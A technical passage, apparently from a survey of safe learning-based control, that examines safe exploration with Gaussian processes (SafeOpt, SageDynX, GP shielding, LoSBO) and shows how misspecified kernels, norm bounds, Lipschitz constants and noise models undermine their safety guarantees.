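SafeMPC's theorem does not guarantee exploration, since it would also hold for a learner that never left the terminal set. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) adds this guarantee for a simpler problem, in which the robot's dynamics are known but the safety function is not. For example, the robot may know how it moves but not where the obstacles are. SafeMDP solved this problem for a finite set of states, and the 2024 method extends that solution to continuous states.

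The GP's lower bounds define a pessimistic safe set. The robot may measure at any point in this set that it can reach and return from safely, as long as the confidence interval there is at least $\varepsilon$ wide. It can therefore pick a nearby point, whereas SafeMDP goes to the most uncertain one.

As in SafeOpt's proof, the squared interval widths at the measured points sum to at most $C_1\beta\gamma$, where $\beta$ here is the squared multiplier. Each measurement adds at least $\varepsilon^2$ to that sum, so the robot takes at most about $C_1\beta\gamma/\varepsilon^2$ measurements in total.

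SafeOpt's bound multiplies this number by roughly the number of reachable points, which gave 43,000 trials in the valley example. With the same values, the new bound is about 2,700 trials, and a finer grid does not change it. The new bound is finite only if $\beta\gamma$ grows more slowly than the number of measurements. This condition holds for the squared exponential kernel, but it holds for a Matérn kernel only if the kernel is smooth enough for the number of variables.

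Prajapat and colleagues' practical algorithm, SageMPC, replans as soon as it has new data and explores only as far as its goal requires. They compared variants of the method on a simulated unicycle and then demonstrated it on a car model among unknown obstacles.

When the dynamics are unknown, the learner can't steer precisely to a state chosen for measurement. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) shows that it doesn't need to. A policy is pessimistically safe if it satisfies the constraints and ends in the terminal set under *every* dynamics function consistent with the GP's confidence intervals. Among these policies, the learner picks one that would reach a state where the dynamics are uncertain under *at least one* of those functions.

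The learner then carries out the policy on the real system. If the system follows the predicted path closely, the learner gets the planned measurement. If the system departs from the path, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere, and the data from where it was inaccurate are also informative.

To make this precise, let $\varepsilon_c$ be the interval width above which a measurement counts as informative. The planner has to aim for a state with a larger width,

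$$\varepsilon_d = \varepsilon_c + L_w(\varepsilon_c + \bar\eta)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(L + L_w)^k,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in the plan, $\bar\eta$ is the largest possible noise and $L_w$ limits how fast the interval width changes with the state. If every state on the real path had an interval narrower than $\varepsilon_c$, the real path would stay close to the planned one. The interval at the planned target would then be narrower than $\varepsilon_d$, which contradicts the choice of target. At least one measurement on every run is therefore informative.

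The sum again reflects errors compounding from step to step. Without noise, and with $L = 1.2$ and $L_w = 0.1$, a ten-step plan has to aim for an interval about 5 times as wide as $\varepsilon_c$. With 31 steps, the length used in the experiments, the factor is more than 1,100. Learning the dynamics to a useful accuracy everywhere would then require an extremely small $\varepsilon_c$, and the bound on the number of runs grows as $1/\varepsilon_c^2$. The paper acknowledges this exponential dependence on the length of the plan when $L$ exceeds 1.

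With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system satisfies its constraints at all times and exploration ends after finitely many runs. By then the learner has certified every policy that is safe on the real system with a margin $\varepsilon$ and can be reached from the already certified policies along a continuous path of such policies. Like SafeOpt, the learner cannot cross a gap of unsafe policies. The margin must grow in proportion to the noise, so it can't be arbitrarily small.

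This method needs no resets, unlike the 2017 method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, whose exploration theorem assumed that the learner could bring the system to any state in the level set. This method makes the weaker assumption that the learner can steer the system between any two states of the terminal set within a fixed number of steps.

Learning everything that is safely learnable would again be wasteful, so the practical algorithm, SageDynX, also optimizes a reward. It compares the best reward under the most favourable dynamics with a lower bound on the reward of a certified policy, and stops exploring once the two are close. It always keeps a way back to the terminal set but normally replans along the way instead of returning.

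Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples any algorithm needs in the worst case. For the squared exponential kernel and $n$ state variables, this bound is of order $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^{n/2}/\varepsilon^2$, while SageDynX needs at most order $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^{2n}/\varepsilon^2$. They describe the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, but these factors can be large. For six variables and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two expressions differ by a factor of about 900,000.

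In simulation, SageDynX controlled a pendulum with two state variables, a racing car with four and a drone with six. The car and the drone violated no constraints in ten runs each. SageDynX's cumulative deviation from the path of a controller that knew the dynamics was about a tenth that of two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored first and optimized afterwards. Computing a control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor with a graphics card, fast enough for real-time use.

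These runs didn't test the theorem as stated. Checking every dynamics function in the set is impractical, so the algorithm samples a few from the GP, 15 for the car and the drone, and finds one action sequence that is safe for all of them. According to *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025), enough samples can cover the whole set if the planner also tightens the constraints. The team didn't tighten them in the experiments, and chose the number of samples by how well it worked. The drone's model also started with data from a grid over all allowed states and inputs, which would be hard to collect safely on a real drone without a controller that could already fly it.

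### Shielding a learning policy

A shield only has to check one action at each step, whereas a planner has to solve an optimization problem. Another policy, typically a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, proposes the action. If that action is too dangerous, the shield replaces it with the backup policy's action.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds a shield from a GP dynamics model. The shield uses the GP to predict the states that would follow if the system took the proposed action once and then followed the backup policy for $N$ steps. It allows the action only if all predicted states are safe and the last is in a terminal set. The safety argument is the same induction as for SafeMPC, but the backup policy provides a simpler way to return to the terminal set. Since the shield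 tests only this return route, it may reject actions for which SafeMPC would have found another safe route.

The user has to supply the backup policy, which is a linear controller, and its terminal set. The neural network trains mostly on trajectories simulated with the GP, where a crash does no harm, and data from the real system improves the GP.

The prediction method is less strict than SafeMPC's. At each step it replaces the distribution of possible states with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance, an approximation called moment matching. It also treats successive model errors as independent, because it adds the GP's uncertainty anew at every step, as in the middle column of the table. The method is faster than simulation, which would require the shield to draw about 46,000 samples each time it checked an action to verify, with 99% confidence, that the action fails with probability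 at most 0.0001.

The safety theorem assumes the true distributions are close enough to Gaussian that their higher moments don't matter. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this with 5,000 simulated trajectories per task. The assumption mostly held for a pole balanced on a cart. In a navigation task with an obstacle, the tests rejected it at 13 of 21 time steps, including every step from the twelfth on. With so many samples, a test can detect small deviations from a Gaussian, but these matter most in the far tails, which determine a failure probability as low as 0.0001.

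Another gap comes from the size of the ellipsoids, which the paper takes from the one-dimensional normal distribution, using 3.72 standard deviations for a probability of 0.0001. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid of that size leaves out 0.8% of a Gaussian's probability. The check is still as strict as intended for a single straight boundary at a single time step, but not for several boundaries over a whole trajectory.

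The experiments covered a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables and nine tasks with two to four, including balancing a pole, driving up a hill and avoiding obstacles. At the end of training, the shielded system had a measured safety probability of 1.000 in every task, averaged over five runs. The theorem's lower bounds on this probability ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. Two standard methods that limit the expected penalty for violations were less safe in most tasks, and one failed in every run of some tasks.

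But these figures describe the end of training. The algorithm starts with random experience, and violations occurred early on, while the GP was still poorly calibrated. The algorithm therefore doesn't meet the standard of safe exploration.

The method had a different limitation on the hopping robot, where the shield overrode the neural network at every step, so the robot collected the full bonus for staying upright but never hopped forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller and the small terminal set they could verify for it. A linear controller can hold such a robot upright only near its resting posture, and any useful hop takes the robot outside the region from which that controller could recover.

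## When the kernel, the norm bound or the Lipschitz constant is wrong

The planners and shields rely on the GP's error bars just as SafeOpt does, so a wrong assumption about the unknown function endangers all of them. SafeOpt has the simplest safety argument, which makes it the easiest place to see what each assumption contributes. The argument has six premises:

- The seed is safe.
- The function belongs to the RKHS of the chosen kernel, with the chosen lengthscale.
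- Its norm in that space is at most $B$.
- Its slope never exceeds $L$, in the versions that use a Lipschitz constant.
- The noise has the assumed form and size.
- The function stays the same throughout the run.

The failure probability $\delta$ only allows for unlucky noise. It doesn't include the chance that one of these premises is false.

### The seed, the slope, the noise and drift

If the seed is unsafe, the first trial fails and the engineer finds out immediately. But if one of the other assumptions is false, the learner may complete dozens of safe trials before one fails.

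Suppose an engineer sets the Lipschitz constant to 1 when it is really 3, and the safety threshold is 0. A lower bound of 0.5 at a measured point then certifies a point at distance 0.5 as safe, because $0.5 - 1 \times 0.5 = 0$. With the true constant, the value there may be as low as $0.5 - 3 \times 0.5 = -1$.

If two readings differ by more than $L$ and the noise allow, $L$ is too small. But readings can't show that $L$ is large enough, because the function may be steepest where nobody has measured. Methods exist for estimating $L$ from data, but Fiedler and colleagues point out that they don't help here, because the queries they need would already have to be safe.

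Engineers set the Lipschitz constant $L$ by judgement. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) describes tests on an Opel Astra in which the team chose two Lipschitz constants from expert knowledge and simulations. The team used 4 and 1.5 when tuning one controller parameter, and raised the first constant to 10 when tuning three.

A false reading can do as much harm as a wrong constant. In the opening one-reading example, a reading of 1 at the seed certified every point within 0.46. Suppose the true value there was 0.2 and a transmission fault changed the reading to 1. A correct reading would have certified no points. Stenger and colleagues warn that outliers badly distort the predictions of a GP with Gaussian noise, because such a model gives them almost no probability. A noise model with heavier tails is less affected by outliers, but it has an additional parameter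 and tends to need more data.

Faults like this occurred during the tests on the Opel, when errors in the communication protocol fed false readings to the optimizer. The paper reports that the method was robust to them, but the safety proof assumes a limit on the measurement error and doesn't cover readings that exceed it.

The noise level is the easiest assumption to check safely. Stenger and colleagues suggest repeating an initial setting several times to find a realistic range for the noise. A few repeats will show the typical scatter at that setting, but not rare outliers or the extra noise at another setting that makes the machine shake and its sensors less accurate.

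The function itself can also change. Wischnewski (2023), in *Robust and data-driven control for autonomous racing*, notes that the force a tyre produces depends on its wear and on environmental conditions, so a controller with the same settings can behave differently by the end of a day's testing.

If the kernel does not include time, the GP averages old and new readings. Suppose the value at the seed was 1 on the first trial and has since fallen to 0. A second reading there, of 0, gives an interval from 0.36 to 0.64. This interval is narrower than the one before the second reading, but it does not contain the current value.

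In this case the original SafeOpt would at least detect a problem. It intersects each interval with the earlier ones, and the first reading gave an interval from 0.79 to 1.19, so the intersection is empty. This means that either a premise is false or the noise was extremely unlikely. The check requires nothing extra, but it only works at points where the intervals have become narrow enough not to overlap, and it may detect the problem only after an unsafe trial.

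Stenger and colleagues describe two ways to deal with stale data. One is to include time in the kernel, as ST-SafeMDP does. The other is to delete old data, either on a schedule or when new readings no longer fit. Both methods have been used to tune controllers under safety constraints. König and colleagues included time in the kernel for a simulated drive with steadily changing friction, and Holzapfel and colleagues reset the data for a quadcopter whose dynamics changed.

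### A wrong lengthscale

In the one-reading example, assuming a lengthscale of 1 when 0.5 is correct doubles the certified distance from 0.23 to 0.46. At $x = 0.46$, the assumed model gives a 2.3% chance that the value is below the threshold. The correct model has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.76 there, so the chance is 20%.

An engineer might therefore choose a short lengthscale to be on the safe side. For the squared exponential kernel, this keeps the function in the RKHS but changes its norm. In $d$ dimensions the norm has the form

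$$\|f\|_\ell^2 = \frac{C}{\ell^{d}} \int |\hat f(\omega)|^2\, e^{\ell^2|\omega|^2/2}\, d\omega,$$

where $\hat f(\omega)$ is the strength of frequency $\omega$ in $f$, and $C$ does not depend on $\ell$. Halving $\ell$ multiplies the factor in front by $2^d$ and makes the exponential smaller. The squared norm therefore grows by at most $2^d$, and the norm by at most $2^{d/2}$. Very broad functions, which contain almost only low frequencies, come close to this limit.

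Halving the lengthscale can increase the required norm bound $B$ by a factor of 1.4 in one dimension, 4 in four and 32 in ten. If $B = 3$ was valid in four dimensions, an engineer who halves the lengthscale may need $B = 12$. The multiplier depends directly on $B$, so the larger bound makes the confidence intervals much wider. If the engineer keeps $B = 3$, the theorem may no longer apply, even though the shorter lengthscale was meant as a precaution.

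Increasing the assumed lengthscale can be worse, because it can put the function outside the RKHS. For example, a single kernel bump with lengthscale 1 has norm 1 in the RKHS for that lengthscale. Its squared strength at frequency $\omega$ is proportional to $e^{-|\omega|^2}$. If the engineer assumes a lengthscale of 2, the weight in the norm integral is proportional to $e^{2|\omega|^2}$, so the integral is infinite and no value of $B$ is valid. The same happens for any assumed lengthscale of at least $\sqrt{2}$. If the learner chooses from a finite list of settings, some finite $B$ is always valid, but the $B$ required grows without limit as the list gets finer.

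Fiedler and colleagues consider the premise that the function lies in the kernel's RKHS much more delicate than it looks. The safety theorem requires the function itself to be in the RKHS, so the choice of kernel matters even when the kernel is universal, as many common ones are. Functions in the RKHS of a universal kernel can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain as closely as desired, but such an approximation can have an enormous norm.

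### Why data cannot bound the norm

If engineers can't derive $B$ from what they know about a machine, the obvious alternative is to estimate it from readings. This runs into a basic obstacle even with perfect sensors. Suppose the learner has exact readings at some points, and let $s$ be the function of smallest norm that passes through them all. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, use the fact that $s$ is the orthogonal projection of $f$ onto the functions that the kernel can build from the measured points. The squared norms therefore add up as in Pythagoras's theorem:

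$$\|f\|_k^2 = \|s\|_k^2 + \|f - s\|_k^2.$$

The learner can compute the first term on the right. The second is the norm of a function that is zero at every measured point, so the readings contain no information about it. The norm of $s$ is therefore only a lower bound on the norm of $f$. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) identifies this as a problem because safety requires an overestimate.

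A short calculation shows what can hide in the second term. Take the squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 and exact readings of 1 at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The smoothest function through them has norm 1.12 and rises to 1.10 in the middle. To reach the threshold of 0 there, $f$ needs a hidden dip of depth 1.10 that is zero at both measured points. The smallest norm of such a dip is its depth divided by the GP's noise-free standard deviation at that point, $1.10/0.175 = 6.3$. Together, the two parts have norm

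$$\sqrt{1.12^2 + 6.3^2} \approx 6.4.$$

A function with norm 1.12 and another with norm 6.4 both fit the two readings, but the second dips to the threshold between them. Assuming $B = 6$ rules out this dip while assuming $B = 7$ does not, and the data don't favour either assumption. With a Matérn kernel ($\nu = 3/2$), a norm of 2.8 is enough for such a dip, because rough functions can drop faster.

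More readings shrink the gaps between measured points but don't close them. The RKHS of a Matérn kernel is a Sobolev space, a space of functions with limited smoothness. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) constructs bumps in such spaces that are exactly zero outside a ball of any chosen radius. A small enough bump fits between any finite set of measured points, so adding it to $f$ changes none of the readings. The squared exponential RKHS contains no such bumps, because its functions can't be exactly zero on a whole interval unless they are zero everywhere. It can still contain a hidden dip, as in the example, because the dip only has to be zero at the measured points.

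Wenzel and colleagues nevertheless propose an estimator. They measure $f$ on increasingly dense sets of points and track the norm of $s$ as it rises. If $f$ is somewhat smoother than membership in the RKHS requires, the missing part of the norm shrinks as a power of the spacing, so they can fit a curve to the norms and extrapolate to its limit. The method needs noise-free measurements that can be taken safely anywhere in the domain. An engineer replacing a slow but known control algorithm with a fast approximation can realistically get these, but a safe explorer has only noisy measurements from the certified set. The method also excludes the squared exponential kernel, and it would still miss a dip narrower than the finest spacing.

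There are several other formulas for the norm, including the integral over frequencies above. According to Fiedler and colleagues, these help with intuition, but except in trivial cases, engineers can't use them to calculate a bound on the norm from realistic knowledge about a machine.

### SafeOpt with the wrong settings

To find out how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions from the RKHS of a squared exponential kernel, each with a norm of exactly 10. They first tested only the error bars. For each function, they generated 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings, fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each set and checked whether the whole function lay within 2 standard deviations of the mean. The error bars failed this check in 27% of cases. The failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so the error bars must have held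 nearly always for many functions and failed most of the time for others.

An interval can fail without causing an unsafe trial, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each function. One version had its multiplier fixed at 2. The others used what they call Real-β-SafeOpt, which recomputes a rigorous multiplier from the data after every trial. SafeOpt and the bound behind this multiplier, which goes back to Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis, already existed, but they knew of no earlier test of the two together. They set $\delta$ to 0.01 and gave Real-β-SafeOpt three norm bounds.

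| Setting | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, for the worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| $B = 2.5$ (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| $B = 10$ (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| $B = 20$ (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

With the correct norm bound, SafeOpt had no unsafe trial in a million runs, although $\delta$ would have allowed 10,000 failed runs. But it was so cautious that almost a third of the runs never started exploring, and doubling $B$ more than doubled that share. Choosing a very large $B$ therefore doesn't solve the problem, and Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody knows what counts as a very large norm for a given machine.

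In the row for $B = 2.5$, the guarantee fails even though the average failure rate, 0.86%, is below the promised 1%. The frequentist guarantee applies to each function separately, and for the worst function more than 13% of runs failed. An engineer with one machine doesn't know which function describes it, so a low average doesn't show that the machine is safe.

In another experiment, the functions came from the RKHS of a Matérn kernel, and the GP used a lengthscale four times too long. Real-β-SafeOpt failed in roughly a tenth of runs, despite its rigorous formula. The exact rate is unclear because the paper gives 12.57% for all runs but 9.43% for the worst function, and the overall rate can't be higher than the worst function's. When the lengthscale was five times too short, the paper reports only that performance was worse.

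Using the wrong type of kernel seemed to matter less. When the functions came from a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 3/2$ and the GP used a squared exponential kernel with the same lengthscale, performance was almost the same as with the correct kernel. In theory this is a serious error, since most of these functions are too rough to belong to the squared exponential RKHS. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that having the correct lengthscale mattered more than having the correct type of kernel.

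They conclude that when no failure is acceptable, safety shouldn't depend on a norm bound, and propose relying on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise instead. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) states more bluntly that algorithms of this type that depend on such a bound currently cannot ensure safety in practice.

### What engineers do instead

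Fiedler and colleagues found in 2024 that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of had replaced the rigorous multiplier with a heuristic. The 2026 survey by Stenger and colleagues reports that most applications to controllers and robots use a constant multiplier. It lists four papers that set the multiplier to 2 and two that set it to 3. GoSafeOpt used 4. The survey also lists eight papers on safe optimization that fixed the GP's hyperparameters, such as its lengthscales and noise level, before the run.

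This differs from ordinary Bayesian optimization, where the survey recommends fitting the hyperparameters to the data as the run proceeds. To see why, suppose the learner in the one-reading example takes its second reading at 0.4 and again observes 1. A common way to fit the lengthscale is maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the readings most probable. Two equal readings are most probable if the function is constant, so the fitted lengthscale is infinite. The GP's lower bound is then 0.85 everywhere, so the learner certifies the whole domain as safe after two readings.

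Stenger and colleagues note that maximum likelihood often does badly with little data, and they recommend adding a prior that keeps the hyperparameters within a realistic range. Such a prior would prevent the infinite lengthscale, but the engineer would again have to choose it by hand, and the safety of early trials would depend largely on that choice.

Hand-set values can be wrong too, as in a case the survey cites. In 2019, Wischnewski and colleagues published an algorithm that adjusted the accelerations an autonomous race car's planner could demand, to find the fastest lap the car could drive safely. According to Wischnewski's thesis, the algorithm monitored safety measures such as the lateral control error, which is how far the car strays sideways from its planned path. Stenger and colleagues write that the 2019 paper reports safety violations caused by misspecified GP hyperparameters.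 The algorithm used a multiplier of 2 and, like many others, a Matérn kernel with short lengthscales. These choices are usually cautious, but a short lengthscale can still be too long if the real function changes quickly.

In practitioners' defence, the survey says that such heuristics often invalidate the guarantee but may still produce useful "cautious" behaviour. Two of its authors, Menn and Trimpe, also co-wrote the 2024 paper with the failure experiments, so they know the objections well.

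The experiments partly support using a fixed multiplier. With a multiplier of 2, 96% of runs had no unsafe trial, even though the functions had a norm of 10, for which the rigorous multiplier is above 10. An engineer who scales the GP's prior variance to the size of the function would start with wider intervals and might do better. The fixed multiplier also let almost every run start exploring. If a failure only means replacing a propeller, this may well be preferable to a rigorous method that stays at its seed in 30% of runs.

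But nobody knows how often this kind of caution fails. A team that tuned ten machines resembling the test functions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one run with an unsafe trial, and most of the risk would fall on a few of the machines. The team can't identify those machines from successful experiments on other hardware, because those successes depended on how well the settings happened to suit that hardware.

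The team also can't find a good multiplier by trial and error, because it would take an unsafe trial to learn that a value is too low. Fiedler and colleagues regard a method tuned this way as solving a different problem, in which some failures are acceptable. A physician treating a patient can't accept such failures, and would need a reason to trust the lengthscale and the multiplier before the first stimulation.

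## Guarantees built on other assumptions

In response to these failures, some researchers replace the norm bound with a quantity that an engineer can judge more easily, or try to estimate the norm. Others give up the guarantee that no trial will be unsafe.

### Safety from a Lipschitz constant

Fiedler and colleagues no longer let the GP decide which points are safe. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), needs a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a limit $E$ on the size of the noise. After a reading $y_t$ at $x_t$, it certifies every point $x$ for which

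$$y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x) \ge h.$$

The true value at $x_t$ is at least $y_t - E$, and $f$ can fall by at most $L\,d(x_t,x)$ between $x_t$ and $x$, so $f(x) \ge h$. If $L$, $E$ and the seed are right, every trial is certain to be safe. The GP still picks the next trial as in SafeOpt, but a wrong kernel or multiplier can only make the search less efficient. An engineer can therefore refit the lengthscale during the run, which would be dangerous with SafeOpt.

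LoSBO drops the norm bound without adding a smoothness assumption, because the original SafeOpt already assumes a Lipschitz constant. It does need a hard limit $E$ on the noise, and Gaussian noise has no such limit. If the engineer sets $E$ to four standard deviations of Gaussian noise, about one reading in 32,000 is too high by more than $E$, and the guarantee becomes probabilistic again.

LoSBO also does not average readings. In the valley example, suppose the noise never exceeds 0.1 and $E = 0.1$. If every reading is exact, the certified set stops at 1.3, where the true value is 0.16. SafeOpt reached 1.4 by combining four readings. To reach 1.4, LoSBO needs a single reading of at least 0.20 at 1.3. If the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, 30% of readings there are high enough. If the noise never exceeds 0.03 but $E$ is still 0.1, no reading is high enough, and the set stays at 1.3.

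Fiedler and colleagues suggest that an engineer may want to set $E$ to twice the noise limit. Otherwise a safe point just above the threshold can give a reading below it, which could trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. With this setting, the set in the example would end at 1.3 even with the most favorable readings.

LoSBO was tested on the same 100 functions of norm 10 as SafeOpt, with 10,000 runs of 20 trials on each function. It had no unsafe trials, and only 0.018% of its runs never started exploring, compared with 30.40% for SafeOpt with the correct norm bound. Its final performance was 90.90%, compared with 82.45% for SafeOpt. LoSBO could explore less conservatively because it used a multiplier of 2, which would have been unsafe in SafeOpt.

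The proof already rules out unsafe trials here, because the team calculated $L$ from the true function and added 10%. The experiment therefore shows how well LoSBO explores when $L$ is right, but not whether an engineer can find such an $L$. LoSBO also lacks an exploration theorem like SafeOpt's. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it can get stuck in pathological cases, though they never saw this happen.

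According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a Lipschitz constant can come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that estimating it is about as hard as estimating the norm. The paper's example of a function with a sudden change shows why. A system multiplies its distance from the target by $a$ at each step. Starting at distance 1, after 10,000 steps it has settled to 0.37 for $a = 0.9999$ but moved away to 2.72 for $a = 1.0001$. The average slope of the final distance with respect to $a$ is almost 12,000 between these two settings. At $a = 0.999$ the slope is only 0.45, so cautious trials there would not reveal the much steeper slope near $a = 1$.

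A Lipschitz constant is still easier to discuss than a norm because it has a physical meaning. An engineer who knows where the system becomes unstable can at least see that $L$ must be large there.

### A limit on drift

LoSBO's argument extends to a function that changes over time if the engineer also knows a limit $L_t$ on the change per trial, as ST-SafeMDP assumes for the lunar rover. A reading $y$ taken at $x'$, $k$ trials ago, then certifies $x$ if

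$$y - E - L\,d(x',x) - L_t\,k \ge h.$$

With a reading of 1, $h = 0$, $E = 0.1$, $L = 1$ and $L_t = 0.05$, the learner can at first go up to 0.9 away from the measured point. This distance shrinks by 0.05 with every trial and reaches zero after 18. As in ST-SafeMDP, certificates expire, so the learner has to repeat measurements before it runs out of safe places to measure.

A kernel that includes time expresses a similar assumption through a lengthscale. It lets the GP keep averaging recent readings, but safety depends on that lengthscale and on a norm bound for a function of both setting and time. Neither version covers an abrupt change, such as a burst tyre.

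### Estimating the norm with random functions

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* keeps the norm bound but estimates it from data. Since readings alone give only a lower bound, the method invents features that the function might have between the measured points. After each trial it does the following:

1. It generates 1,000 random functions. Each is a sum of about 500 kernel bumps, most of them with random positions and heights. The heights of the bumps at the measured points are then adjusted so that the function fits the readings.
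2. It calculates the norms of these functions and sorts them.
3. It discards some of the largest norms as outliers and uses the largest remaining one as $B$.

A neural network also predicts the norm, and the algorithm uses this prediction as a minimum for $B$. The guarantee doesn't depend on the network being right.

The user picks two probabilities, $\gamma$ and $\kappa$. With confidence $1-\kappa$, the estimate is at least the true norm with probability $1-\gamma$, where $\kappa$ allows for an unrepresentative batch of random functions. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, which lets the algorithm discard about 78 of the 1,000 norms. With a failure probability of $\delta = 0.01$ for the confidence intervals, the safety theorem guarantees with confidence 0.99 that all trials in a run are safe with probability $0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.891$, so about one run in nine could include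 an unsafe trial.

The theorem assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the invented ones. To see what this means, take exact readings and let $s$ be the function of smallest norm through them. Let $g$ be the sum of the random bumps in an invented function $\rho$, and $s_g$ the function of smallest norm that agrees with $g$ at the measured points. Then $\rho = s + (g - s_g)$, and the squared norms add up as before:

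$$\|\rho\|_k^2 = \|s\|_k^2 + \|g - s_g\|_k^2.$$

The first term is the familiar lower bound from the data. The second stands in for what the data can't show. It depends on where the learner measured but not on the values it measured. The rest comes from the random generator, whose settings the engineer chose.

In the experiments, the random heights of the bumps were uniform between −1 and 1. With 500 bumps, the average squared norm of $g$ is $500/3$, so a typical norm is about 13. If a machine's function had norm 50 and its first readings were small, the estimate would almost certainly be too low.

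The paper acknowledges that the assumption imposes a prior on the function and so essentially makes the guarantee Bayesian. It defends the assumption by arguing that the generator can cover a wide range of functions and that the estimate tightens as data arrive, whereas SafeOpt keeps its initial guess.

In a test on 200 random functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norm twice, although $\gamma$ alone would have allowed about 20 such cases. The test was mild because every true norm was below the random part's typical norm of 13.

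The full algorithm also estimates separate norms on small cubes around the measured points. A function is often roughest in its unsafe region, so its norm near the safe trials can be much smaller than its norm over the whole domain, and a smaller norm permits faster exploration. But each cube needs its own valid estimate, so with five cubes per measurement, 20 trials require 100 valid estimates. The theorem applies the guarantee to each cube and doesn't add up the cubes' failure probabilities.

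The team tried the algorithm on six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and a four-legged robot. They trained a policy for each task with reinforcement learning, changed the simulated conditions, for example by adding wind, and then tuned a constant correction to the policy's actions. The algorithm improved the reward in all six tasks without violating the limit. SafeOpt often violated the limit when its assumed norm was small, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when the norm was large. The algorithm also completed 30 safe trials on a real inverted pendulum.

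### Estimating the norm from dense measurements

The superconvergence method of Wenzel and colleagues fills in the missing part of the norm by extrapolation. Let $q$ be the largest distance from any point in the domain to the nearest measured one. If $f$ is smoother than membership in the RKHS requires, then

$$\|f - s\|_k \le C\,q^{p}$$

for some constant $C$ and some $p > 0$ that depends on the extra smoothness. This fast convergence is called superconvergence. Suppose the squared norms of $s$ on three grids are 18, 19 and 19.5, and each grid has half the spacing of the one before. The increases halve each time, so the limit is 20 and the estimated norm is 4.47.

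A second version of the algorithm is meant to give an upper bound. It fits a curve to the differences between successive interpolants and adds up the remaining differences as a geometric series. Wenzel and colleagues tested both versions on functions whose norms they could calculate. The table shows the upper-bound version's results for $\sin(2\pi x)$ on the interval from −1 to 1, under three Matérn kernels.

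| Kernel | True norm | Estimated upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Roughest | 4.49880 | 4.49873 |
| Intermediate | 21.19 | 21.29 |
| Smoothest | 64.69 | 65.03 |

The estimates are very accurate, but the first is slightly too low, even though this version always gave an upper bound according to the paper's text. The error is too small to matter in practice, but it shows that the theorem about ever denser grids isn't a guarantee for a finite grid. Wenzel and colleagues call the algorithms partly heuristic. In the table, the same sine wave has a norm 14 times as large under the smoothest kernel as under the roughest, which shows why engineers have so little intuition for norms.

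The tests used up to 513 exact measurements in one dimension and 6,561 in two, far more than a drone or a patient could provide. In the paper's application, a known control law for a chemical reactor, the estimated norm was 45.96. The team then approximated the control law from 50 points, and the resulting error bound held at every point on a test grid of 10,000.

An engineer with a good simulator could estimate the norm of the simulated safety function in the same way. To use that estimate on the machine, the engineer would have to assume the real function is no more complex than the simulated one.

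### Sampling the noise

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* assumes the norm is known and replaces the assumption about noise. The engineer supplies a noise distribution that a computer can sample from. The distribution may have heavy tails, and its spread may depend on the setting.

In each round $i$, the algorithm draws a batch of noise values and uses the largest absolute value, $\bar\epsilon_i$, as a bound for that round. For a single function and the paper's settings, it needs 71 draws in the first round and 171 in round 200. After $t$ rounds, the confidence multiplier is at most

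$$\|f\|_k + \sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\bar\epsilon_i^{\,2}},$$

where $\eta$ is the noise variance set in the GP. The theorem states that, with confidence $1-\kappa$, all trials are safe and the final result is near-optimal with probability at least $1-\nu$. The experiments used $\nu = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.001$.

The proof has a gap because it assumes the noise stays within its bound in every round, while over 200 rounds the noise would exceed a bound about once on average. This probably does little harm for Gaussian noise, because the interval only requires the *sum* of the squared bounds to exceed the sum of the squared errors. Each bound is the largest of many draws, so the first sum is usually larger by a wide margin. The multiplier keeps growing roughly as $\sqrt{t}$ because the method never lets errors of opposite sign cancel.

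In a test with heavy-tailed noise, the algorithm stayed safe and a standard one didn't. But the standard algorithm assumed a noise level of 0.00001, while the actual standard deviation was about 0.22 times the size of the setting, which is thousands of times larger over most of the domain. The failure is therefore better evidence of the effect of that error than of the effect of heavy tails. The paper also reports 200 safe trials on a simulated robot arm, with two controller parameters, Gaussian noise and an assumed norm of 1.

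A noise distribution is easier to check than a norm, because one can measure the noise at the seed by repeating trials there. But those trials don't show how the noise changes elsewhere, or the rare values that matter most when the distribution is heavy-tailed.

### Allowing a few failures

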